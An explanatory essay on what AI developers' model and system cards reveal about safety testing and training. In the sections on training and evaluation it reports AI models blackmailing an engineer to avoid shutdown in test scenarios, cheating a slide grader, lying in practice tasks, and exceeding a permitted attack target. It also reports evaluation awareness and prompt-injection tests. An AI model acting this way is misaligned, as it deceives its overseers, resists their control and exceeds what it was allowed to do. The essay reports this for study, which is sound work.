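# What AI Developers' Published Model Reports Reveal and Conceal About Safety Work

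## What a model report is and what it is for

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a release report, a document about the model that can be anywhere from a few pages to a few hundred pages long. Developers call these documents technical reports, model cards or system cards. Most cover, in different proportions, what the model can do, how the developer built it, which safety tests the developer ran and where the model still fails.

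Outsiders depend on these documents because they can see so little else. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is available only as an online service run by the developer or a cloud partner, so users cannot inspect its training or switch off its protections. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. That allows much more outside testing, but the company usually keeps the training data and the records of how it made its choices. Publication has been largely voluntary. For instance, Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations (Fortune, 2025). Some laws now impose duties as well.

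### How a developer makes and releases a model

Work on a model begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large amount of data and trains a neural network to predict it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video among the model's pretraining data. Safety work at this stage is mostly deciding what goes into the data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company filters its data to reduce personal information, and it began working to improve the model's alignment (roughly, making it act as its makers intend) with the composition of the pretraining data.

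A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or refuse requests. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as a question with a good answer or a dangerous request with a refusal. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores are based on which answers people prefer, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method named in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

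Most safety training, the part of training meant to shape how a model behaves, happens in these two stages. Google (2026) described using both to align its models with its content policies, and OpenAI built its rules for users under 18 into this phase of Astra's training. Such training may not change the model's underlying abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about the same on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and concluded that its exam skills came mainly from pretraining. A model trained to refuse a question may well still be able to answer it, so refusal rates and capability scores measure different things.

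Developers also test the model during this process. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google may start a round of capability tests when a training run finishes, and it uses the scores to decide whether the model needs a fuller examination. Some tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help with serious harm such as making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Others check the model's conduct, including whether it refuses what it should, tells the truth about its own work and stays within its instructions. Developers also use red-teaming, in which people or other AI models try to make the system misbehave.

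The developer then has to decide whether to release the model. Several large developers have a safety framework, a published policy that links capabilities to the protections, or safeguards, they require. A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold in such a policy. Meta (2026) rated its model Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" in at least one domain before any safeguards, added and tested several layers of them, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model on that basis. Some safeguards work outside the model. For example, Google uses filters that catch harmful material and extra instructions that apply only in certain conditions.

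A developer often makes a deployment decision before the public release, because its own staff may use the model earlier. For Astra, OpenAI required alignment tests before internal deployment, restricted access for an initial period, and paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules.

### The kinds of document

A technical report is the closest of these documents to a scientific paper. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) introduces a family of models, and its abstract leads with coding and reasoning performance and the strongest model's ability to process three hours of video.

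A model card is shorter and follows a set outline. Google DeepMind defines one in its *Model cards* index as a simple, structured overview of a model's design and evaluation. The index runs from the first Gemini to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and includes cards for music generators and robots. The Gemini 3 Pro card is typical.

A system card broadens the subject from the model to the product people use, including its filters and access rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A document about the model alone would omit these safeguards, which are the main safety difference between the two.

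A safety-framework report compares a model with the thresholds in the developer's own policy. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro lists a result and a verdict for each risk domain, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* contains the evidence behind that model's launch. Google DeepMind publishes its full results in these reports and summarizes them in its model cards.

A periodic risk report resembles a release report but follows the calendar instead of the release schedule. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one appears every three to six months. It covers all the company's publicly available models, plus models used only internally if they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. Anthropic published the first in February 2026, and its table of contents includes the line "[Appendix redacted]". According to Axios'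 *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August edition covered an internal model, "Model 2", that the company did not plan to release, and raised the estimated risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers relying on system cards would not have learned about Model 2, because it had no release.

Developers use these names loosely. On February 6, 2026, Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Four days later, another entry in the report's change log referred to the previous model's "model card". That entry also changed the wording of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match what the company had originally promised. Because developers can revise these reports after publishing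 them, a quotation from one needs a date.

### From the two-page card to the split release

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in January 2019) proposed the model card because systems such as face recognition had turned out to work much worse for some groups of people than for others, and users discovered this only after the systems were in use. The card was a record of one or two pages with nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations. Its main content was test results broken down by group, such as age or sex, and by combinations of groups. In the paper's sample card for a program that detects smiles, these results showed that the program wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other people, which an average would have hidden.

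Two features of the proposal still shape release reports. First, Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to give only minimal information about training data and did not ask them to reveal proprietary techniques. Their second sample card, for a program that scores how toxic a comment is, already listed its training data as proprietary, with a short description. Second, they meant a card to accompany a model after a separate, careful review had found that the model's likely benefits outweighed its risks. They also acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and they named third-party audits as one of the other tools that transparency would need.

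The idea spread widely. By 2024 there were enough cards for *What's documented in AI?* (2024) to analyse 32,000 of them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, marked a change in what a leading developer would put in a technical paper. OpenAI disclosed that it had pretrained the model on public and licensed data and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing both competition and safety. It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing those reasons against the scientific value of openness. A long system card follows the appendix and describes risks such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and what the company had done about them.

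One chart in the GPT-4 report is an example of this kind of selective openness. OpenAI wanted to show that it could forecast a large model's performance from small ones. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, some trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here L is the model's prediction error, C is the computing power used in training, a and b are constants that set how fast error falls as computing power grows, and c is the error that no amount of computing power removes. The forecast for GPT-4 was very accurate. But the chart's horizontal axis sets GPT-4's own computing power at 1, so readers can see how accurate the forecast was but not how much computing power GPT-4 used.

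Three years later the separation had gone further. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a launch post, a short safety overview and a system card. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, consists mostly of capability claims, customers' praise and tables comparing the model's scores with those of rivals. It has a shorter passage on alignment and refers readers to the card for details of the safeguards. Most of the card describes safety tests, and only two short paragraphs cover data and training.

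Because of this split, readers learn different things depending on which document they read. In the launch post, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. The test was modelled on an earlier incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The previous model, running without production safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to clarify how this test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card's opening summary now mentions the limits that arise from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The summary in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is otherwise nearly identical but lacks that sentence.

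Developers rarely explain why they divide things this way, but the incentives are fairly plain. A launch post is for customers. A closed developer that keeps its methods secret has less to put in a scientific paper, but it still needs somewhere to publish its safety results, because its own framework, its public promises and now the law call for them. Pace probably matters too, because versions come out faster than anyone wants to write long papers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the company planned to publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, with separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

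Open-weight developers face different incentives and tend to write a single technical paper in which safety is one subject among many. They gain little from keeping a model's architecture secret once anyone can download it, and the people who will run and adapt the model need the technical detail. Google DeepMind's open-weight *Gemma 4 31B* is one exception. Its download page links to both a launch post and a technical report, and Google's index also lists a model card for Gemma 4.

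### When a report counts as evidence

If a model card is only as reliable as its author is honest, outsiders need a way to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. A workable test is that a release report supports a safety claim only if the claim is specific enough to turn out false, readers can trace it to a method, a result and a decision, and someone outside the company can check it. The method includes which version of the model the developer tested, on what tasks and with what help. The result is what happened, including failures, and the decision is what the developer did in response.

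For example, Google claimed that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached "Cyber Uplift Level 1", the point at which it would help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm. Google gave the model hacking challenges set at the level of an experienced professional, and interpreted the scores using experts' estimates of what each phase of major past attacks had cost. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of the test, but none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish. These results reached an "alert threshold", an early warning that the level may be near. Google decided that the model had not reached the level itself, kept its protections in place and judged the model acceptable to deploy.

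All four parts are there, which is not true of many safety claims. But the link between the result and the decision is weak. Google's table of key results does not give a score that would have counted as reaching the level, so a reader who would set a lower threshold cannot tell how close the model came. The outside check is also partial, because independent groups tested "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, and only Google's own evaluations found no material difference in the final one.

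The Astra card says that OpenAI filtered the training data to reduce personal information. It doesn't describe how the filtering worked or give a figure for how much personal information remained. The claim may well be true, but readers have no way to check it.

Reported results are harder to check when a model is closed. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on Astra without the surrounding safeguards, and outside users cannot repeat those tests because they only have access to the model with the safeguards on. The company also cautions that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so two people testing a model under the same name may be testing different versions. With an open-weight model, anyone can keep a fixed copy and run the test again.

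When publishing a full report would reveal too much, outside reviewers can still check it in private. Anthropic considers a risk report "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. When such a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside reviewer to see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion on the report and on whether the redactions were justified.

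## How much of each report is about safety

Most pages in recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are about safety tests and safeguards, and very little of the text explains how the developer trained the model. By contrast, most documentation for downloadable models describes training, and far less of it describes limitations. The measured share of safety content depends heavily on what one counts as safety and which documents one includes.

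### A page count of three system cards

Developers do not publish this breakdown, so the figures here come from counting pages using the cards' tables of contents. Each page goes into one of four categories. Training method covers the training data and how the developer trained the model. Capability results are scores for useful work such as coding, mathematics or answering medical questions. Safety tests and safeguards cover harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, bias, honesty, factual errors, misaligned behaviour and the protections around the model. "Other" covers summaries, contents pages and introductions. It also includes model welfare, which concerns whether a model has interests of its own that matter morally, because those pages are about harm to the model rather than harm from it.

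When a section starts partway down a page, the whole page counts toward the first section that starts on it. The count stops before appendices and reference lists.

Biology and cybersecurity tests are hard to classify. A test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, for example, measures a capability, and a developer can use the same score to promote the model. These tests are counted as safety here because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

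Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, has 147 pages, and 65 of them (44%) are in the chapter on alignment. One part of that chapter, on examining the model's internal workings instead of its answers, takes 26 pages, more than any other whole chapter. Another 25 pages cover tests under the company's safety framework, and 14 cover cyber capabilities. Shorter chapters deal with safeguards (9 pages), the safety of the model when it acts as an agent (7), honesty (5) and reward hacking (4), which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task. Together, all these safety chapters take up 129 pages, or 88% of the card. Including the nine pages on model welfare would bring the total to 138 pages, or 94%. The share is so high partly because the card has no chapter on general capabilities. Anthropic made most of its claims about those in its launch announcement.

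The table applies the same rule to two newer cards, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The descriptions of training are too short to get a page of their own, so the table counts them as "other".

| System card | Pages counted | Training method | Capability results | Safety tests and safeguards | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
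| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 147 | within a 5-page introduction | 0 | 129 (88%) | 18 (12%) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 19 | one paragraph | 1 (5%) | 15 (79%) | 3 (16%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 205 | under a page | 40 (20%) | 125 (61%) | 40 (20%) |

Between the two Anthropic cards, the share of pages about safety fell from 88% to 61%, but the number of safety pages barely changed. The share fell because the newer card has 40 pages of capability results and a welfare chapter that grew from 9 pages to 27. The mix of safety subjects did change, with alignment falling from 65 pages to 49.

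Other Anthropic cards do include capability results. Mowshowitz, a writer who covers most major releases, reviewed the November 2025 card in *Claude Opus 4.5* and described it as a 150-page book that included the company's capability assessments. Mowshowitz thought including them made sense because capability bears directly on safety. The Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 puts the capability results before the safety tests.

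The safety share also depends heavily on whether biology and cyber tests count as safety work. If they counted as capability results, the share for the Fable 5.1 card would drop from 61% to about 50%. The share for the GPT-5.5 Instant card would drop from 79% to 37%, because those tests take up eight of its 19 pages. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in the Instant line that OpenAI treated as highly capable in both fields. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether its card is mainly a safety document.

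### The missing pages on training

Training takes up almost none of the GPT-6 Astra card. The card is about 28,000 words long, according to a count by the newsletter Free Systems (2026) in *Model Cards*, an online index of such documents. OpenAI described its data and training in two paragraphs totaling about 110 words, or 0.4% of the card.

These passages also change little between releases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the training section of Anthropic's November 2026 card and those of earlier cards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes the system card as lengthy but lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

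Counting by heading misses some of what a card contains about training. In the Fable 5.1 card, seven pages of the alignment chapter review what Anthropic found in the training data, including cases where the model cheated and lied in practice tasks. The count reasonably classes those pages as safety tests, but they are also evidence about training.

Some information is in other documents. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data and states that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. Counting only the system card would miss all of this. Similarly, a count of only Google's model cards would miss the fuller results in its safety-framework reports.

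Three cards from two companies are a small sample, and other developers divide their space differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared documents from five developers and found the most extensive safety evaluations in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, and the most detailed reporting on the whole system in Anthropic's for Claude 4.5. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk (risk from knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses). The documentation for Llama 4, Meta's open-weight model, covered safeguards and critical risks but also emphasized energy and environmental costs, fine-tuning, and quantization, which compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware.

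### Cards for models anyone can download

The broadest evidence on downloadable models comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. *What's documented in AI?* examined the site as it stood on October 1, 2022, and found model cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models. The paper gives this share as 44.2%, but the two numbers work out to 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

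The researchers used a program to search each card for keywords that marked seven standard sections. They found a training section in 74.3% of cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Safety testing was not one of the seven, so the study cannot show what share of cards had a safety section. The limitations figure is the nearest substitute.

Cards for the 100 most popular models were fuller, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards. Of these 100 cards, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. But much of the text under "limitations" was protective, and 89.2% of those sections in the top 100 contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not for production use.

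A filled-in section may also have taken very little effort. Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and in 542 of them the text came from a model-building tool that writes part of the card automatically. In an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards by hand for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models.

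Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 Hugging Face cards three years later. More than 90% gave the architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias and fairness. The two studies differ too much to show that reporting of evaluation rose from 15% to over 90%. The second sample is much smaller, and Mamirov and colleagues judged whether a card contained the information, while the earlier study was based on a search for section markers.

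The later paper also overstates one of its results. A caption describes safety-critical categories as often falling below 50%, but the text puts safety evaluation, bias and out-of-scope uses all at 60% or more. The only figure it gives below 50% is around 20%, for interpretability, which covers how a model arrives at its outputs. The paper's more useful finding is that authors frequently mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but seldom described them in detail.

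Both studies suggest that people who share models with other developers write first about building and running the models. Neither study is a good guide to the technical papers of large open-weight developers. The 32,111 cards came from 6,392 accounts and reflect the habits of a wide community more than those of a few well-funded companies.

### How xAI scored near 80%

Besides counting pages, one can list the subjects a report ought to cover and check which ones it includes. Mamirov and colleagues did this for 50 models, using a 100-point scale with 25 points for safety evaluation and another 20 for critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. They described the scale as having 23 subsections, but their table lists 36, whose points add up to 100.

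The scoring is automatic. For each subject, a program searches the web for cards, reports, blog posts and code pages about the model. Three language models then read the results and label the subject "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by majority vote. The whole process cost less than $3.

The paper reports the total points that the 50 models lost on each subject. The largest losses were 148 points for deception, 124 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 for child safety. Each of these subjects is worth four points per model, or 200 points across all 50, so the models lost 74% of the available points for deception, 62% for hallucinations and 58% for child safety.

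More strangely, the paper puts xAI at about 80%, in a leading group with Microsoft and Anthropic, while most providers fall below 60%. Yet xAI ranks near the bottom of both the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

The likely explanation is that Mamirov and colleagues gave points for coverage. Their "detailed" label requires specific and substantive information, so a passing mention earns less. But the score doesn't depend on whether a test was hard enough, whether the model did well on it, or whether the company acted on a bad result. A document with specific passages on weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) can score 14 points even if the tests were weak and the model failed them. The Grok 4.1 document concentrated on subjects like these.

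Sources also disagree about how much xAI had published. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) called Grok 4.6, from August 2026, the first Grok model with any kind of extensive model card. xAI had scored about 80% months earlier. That score is best read as a sign that xAI's documents touched on most of the listed subjects, and it is weak evidence of how safe the models were.

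### Long cards and their readers

Campsie and colleagues, writing for Free Systems, collected 22 model and system cards, totaling roughly 476,000 words, to condense the evidence about each model onto something the size of a trading card. They reported that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

These two figures are inconsistent if both describe the same documents. A total of 476,000 words across 22 cards averages about 21,600 words per card, while 22 cards averaging 30,700 words would total about 675,000. The higher average may cover only the documents that developers call system cards and exclude the much shorter model cards. For example, 15 system cards averaging 30,700 words and seven model cards averaging about 2,200 would produce the stated total. Campsie and colleagues did not give the split, so the lower average is the safest figure for the whole collection.

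Anthropic's cards are the longest on average, but their length has varied a lot. The Opus 4.5 card had 150 pages. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* gives a length of 244 pages for the Opus 4.8 card, and the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 319 for the Fable 5 card. The reviewer admitted to skipping parts of the Fable 5 card. The later Fable 5.1 card was about a hundred pages shorter.

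Longer reports can help outsiders, because a result in an overlong document is still easier to check than an unpublished one. But if a reviewer who specializes in these cards skips parts of them, a policymaker or journalist will probably read little beyond the summary. Campsie and colleagues took Mowshowitz's book-length reviews as a sign of how hard the underlying record had become to follow.

Longer cards have not made models much easier to compare, either. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Even when two developers used the same test, they often differed in which tasks they included, what tools they gave the model or how long they let it reason. Two cards could therefore devote the same share of their length to safety and have almost no results in common.

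### Failures have no chapter of their own

The table has no column for known failures because developers rarely give them their own heading. They report most failures in the chapter on whatever they were testing. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, OpenAI used asterisks to mark two significant declines in a table of scores for disallowed content. The model's score for avoiding gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703, and its score for avoiding disallowed sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806. OpenAI mentioned a third decline, in resistance to jailbreaks, partway through a sentence about how provisional the results are. A count of headings would put all three declines under safety tests, along with results that had improved.

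Anthropic's summaries have the same feature. The Opus 5.5 card reports in a single sentence that the model improved in conversations about biological weapons and got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used one paragraph to report both low rates of unnecessary refusals and some regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm.

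Other problems appear only in a change log. Anthropic first wrote that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, but later corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test set. Its reported scores came from a third, semi-private set that it had not trained on. OpenAI used Astra's change log to correct results on a medical test that it had run with the wrong settings. Each entry is at most a few lines long, though both affect how much a reader should trust the results.

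A few headings do name a problem. The Fable 5.1 card has one page on an incident during external testing and a short section on possible blind spots in the company's automated audit of the model's behaviour. But adding up such pages would be misleading. The total would miss failures mentioned only in passing, so a developer that put every failure under a clear heading would seem to have the most.

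### Using the share

The safety share is most useful for noticing what is missing. The Astra card spends 0.4% of its length on safety training, and however one classifies the rest, 110 words is too few to explain the safety training of a frontier model. Comparing one developer's cards over time can also reveal a change of emphasis, if the reader compares page counts as well as percentages.

Comparisons between developers are much weaker, because a company can change the share of its report that covers safety without changing how many safety tests it runs. Moving capability results to a launch post raises the share, and adding a chapter on mathematics lowers it.

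A high share of safety pages also includes passages that do not support any conclusion, because they count as safety reporting in any page tally. Mowshowitz complained that Google, in its brief account of its Gemini 3 Pro tests, repeatedly called a test informative and then withheld the results. He wrote in the same review that the 150-page Opus 4.5 card had several cases of this too.

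## What reports say about safety training

Recent release reports rarely come close to a full account of safety training, which would let a reader connect what the developer did with how the model changed. For each part of the training, such an account would give the amount and source of the data, who or what judged the model's answers, and how often the model misbehaved before and after. Closed developers usually only name a technique. Most open-weight developers describe their methods in far more detail, but mainly for capabilities such as coding and mathematics.

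### Filtering the training data

A useful description of data filtering would cover what the developer tried to remove, how the filter identified it, what share of the data the filter removed and how often it made mistakes. Ideally, the developer would also compare small models trained with and without the filter.

The card for GPT-5.5 Instant covers data and training in less than a page. OpenAI says it filters data for quality, reduces personal information and uses "safety classifiers" to keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. It gives no amounts and doesn't say whether "harmful" includes instructions for growing a dangerous virus. In the introduction, OpenAI says its approach to safety is similar to the one it used for earlier models in the series, so readers have to look for details in older cards. The short passage in the GPT-6 Astra card is no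 more specific.

Open-weight developers write much more about filtering, but its purpose is to make their models more capable. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a model with 744 billion parameters, describes one classifier that picks out high-quality web pages and another that recovers useful facts from poor ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes removing machine-generated and templated pages because training on too much of this text can degrade a model. Neither developer describes a filter for dangerous content, though DeepSeek says it largely reused the data processing from its previous model.

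The Allen Institute for AI took a third approach with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and released the data itself. It published about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining, the mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens made from it, and the code that processed the data. Anyone can search that text for virology protocols or working malware. This is stronger evidence than any description, but readers have to do most of the work of examining the data themselves.

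### Examples and rewards

An outsider would want to know how many of the example conversations used in fine-tuning dealt with dangerous requests or honesty, and who wrote them. The important details about the rewards used in reinforcement learning are the grading criteria and how they apply to answers that are both helpful and harmful.

*GLM-5* gives one of the clearer public accounts of a reward system. For coding, the developers built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software problems in nine programming languages, with tests that check whether the model's code works. For general conversation, they combined three kinds of grader. Fixed rules are precise but can only check simple things. Models trained to output a score are efficient and consistent, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Language models that judge answers are harder to exploit, but their scores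 vary more.

These graders reward correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks such as translation. Refusing dangerous requests is not among the listed criteria, and the example conversations cover only general chat, reasoning, and coding and agent work. The nearest thing to safety training is the effort to reduce factual errors and made-up claims. A keyword search for "alignment" would give the wrong impression, because one of the report's several uses of the word, "human-style alignment", refers to making the model's writing less verbose and formulaic.

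*GLM-5* has a passage about presentation slides that could serve as a good example for reporting on safety training, but it has no comparable passage about dangerous requests. During reinforcement learning, the model found ways to cheat the grader, such as cutting off text that was too long for the page. The developers described and illustrated the cheating, and closed the loopholes in the program that drew the slides. They also reported that the share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92% over the whole training process.

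DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then taught a single model to imitate them. The final model learned by minimizing

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ gives the final model's probabilities for each next token, π_Eᵢ gives those of specialist i, D_KL measures how far apart the two are, and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. If one specialist was trained for safety, its weight would roughly show how much safety counted when DeepSeek merged the skills. DeepSeek's account of the method does not mention a safety specialist or give any of the weights.

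These developers may still have done a good deal of safety training and not thought it worth a section in a technical paper, but an outsider can't tell from the reports.

Model cards for closed models contain many safety results but very little about what produced them. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that it had trained the model to respond safely in acute situations, including self-harm. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 91.3% of the model's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant. These are two different models, so the comparison can't show what the training did. To measure its effect, OpenAI would need to test the same model before and after the training.

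Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 does better on what happened during training, thanks to its seven pages on cheating and lying in practice tasks.

### Written rules

Some developers publish the rules they want a model to follow. Anthropic has a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. Outsiders can judge a model against these documents, but cannot tell from them how much the rules influenced training or whether the model follows them. A full description would include which version the developer used, how it turned the text into examples and rewards, and how often the finished model departs from it.

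*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic did this in one set of experiments. The researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude write situations in which a user needs advice on a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted a reply, reread the conversation alongside the relevant section, and rewrote the reply to fit that section better. The researchers then trained new models on the results.

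Some models were also trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which risks teaching them to recite the text without acting on it. Models that remembered the constitution better also behaved better in a blackmail test, which suggests that they had absorbed at least some of it. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. The published constitution is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than of Claude's behaviour.

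### Training against attacks

Developers can also train a model to resist jailbreaks. Readers need to know which kinds of attack the developer used, whether it reserved some for testing, and whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The best example is an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a safety filter. The developers took plain and disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset and had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight chat model, answer each one eight times. They discarded cases where all eight answers were safe or all eight were unsafe, because those give the model nothing to learn from. That left 13,700 samples for the model's reasoning mode and 6,700 for its ordinary mode.

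Qwen measured the results using two other models as judges instead of Qwen3Guard, to avoid favoring a model that had only learned to get high ratings from one judge. It also tracked refusals and scores in mathematics, coding and science. Qwen's account takes only a few paragraphs and covers most of what an outsider would ask for. But it describes an experiment on one small model, so it reveals little about how Qwen trained its main releases.

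One test in the GPT-5.5 Instant card measures resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while using a tool. The score rose from 0.561 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.992 for GPT-5.2 Instant and has stayed near that level since. The test uses known attacks, and the card's chapter on robustness doesn't make clear whether OpenAI also trained on them. If it did, the model may have learned to recognize those attacks and little else, but if it didn't, the improvement is much more impressive.

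The table rates what four reports disclose about safety training. "Disclosed" means that a reader could check the claim or repeat the method, and "mentioned" means that the developer gives the claim or method without enough detail to do so. For GPT-5.5 Instant, the ratings cover the chapters on training, safety and robustness, but not the later one on biological and cyber risks. For DeepSeek-V4, they cover the chapters on data, training and evaluation. The table omits written rules because developers usually publish them separately.

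| Part of safety training | GPT-5.5 Instant (closed) | GLM-5 (open-weight) | DeepSeek-V4 (open-weight) | Olmo 3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out harmful data | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Disclosed, as data and code |
| Examples or rewards for safe behaviour | Mentioned, for self-harm | Mentioned, for factual errors only | Absent | Disclosed, as data and code |
| Training against attacks | Absent | Absent | Absent | Any such data is open to inspection |
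| Safety scores before and after training | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disclosed, by training stage |

Olmo 3's developers disclosed far more than the others by releasing the training data and code for every stage. But the paper's main results table covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat, and the safety scores appear later in the paper.

### Why a score depends on the training data

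These omissions matter more because test scores are not enough on their own, as Kutasov and colleagues show. Their work began with a problem in Claude 4 models, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools.

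Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by acting unethically, and kept about 10,000 conversations in which the AI didn't do so. After this training, the model misbehaved in 15% of tests, down from 22%, a surprisingly small improvement given how closely the examples resembled the test. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also included reasoning about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

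Training on the test cases improved the score to 1%, but mostly by teaching the models to pass that test. Their results on a broader automated audit, which the researchers had kept separate from the training, did not improve as much.

The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These look quite different from the test, where the AI faces the dilemma and has to act. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best of those compared on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its replies to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. (The introduction gives the best result as zero, but the detailed figures imply about 1%.)

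The same problem affected released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios, scored 0% on the same kind of test. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The blackmail scores alone would have made the two models look about equally safe.

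A reviewer in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* described training on such scenarios as "quietly degrading the evaluations as a signal". The same worry applies to the test of whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its permitted target, so OpenAI's later note on how that test related to Astra's training matters more than a typical correction.

Anthropic has not solved the underlying problem. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the failures Kutasov and colleagues found, and suggests that their successes may not extend to untested situations.

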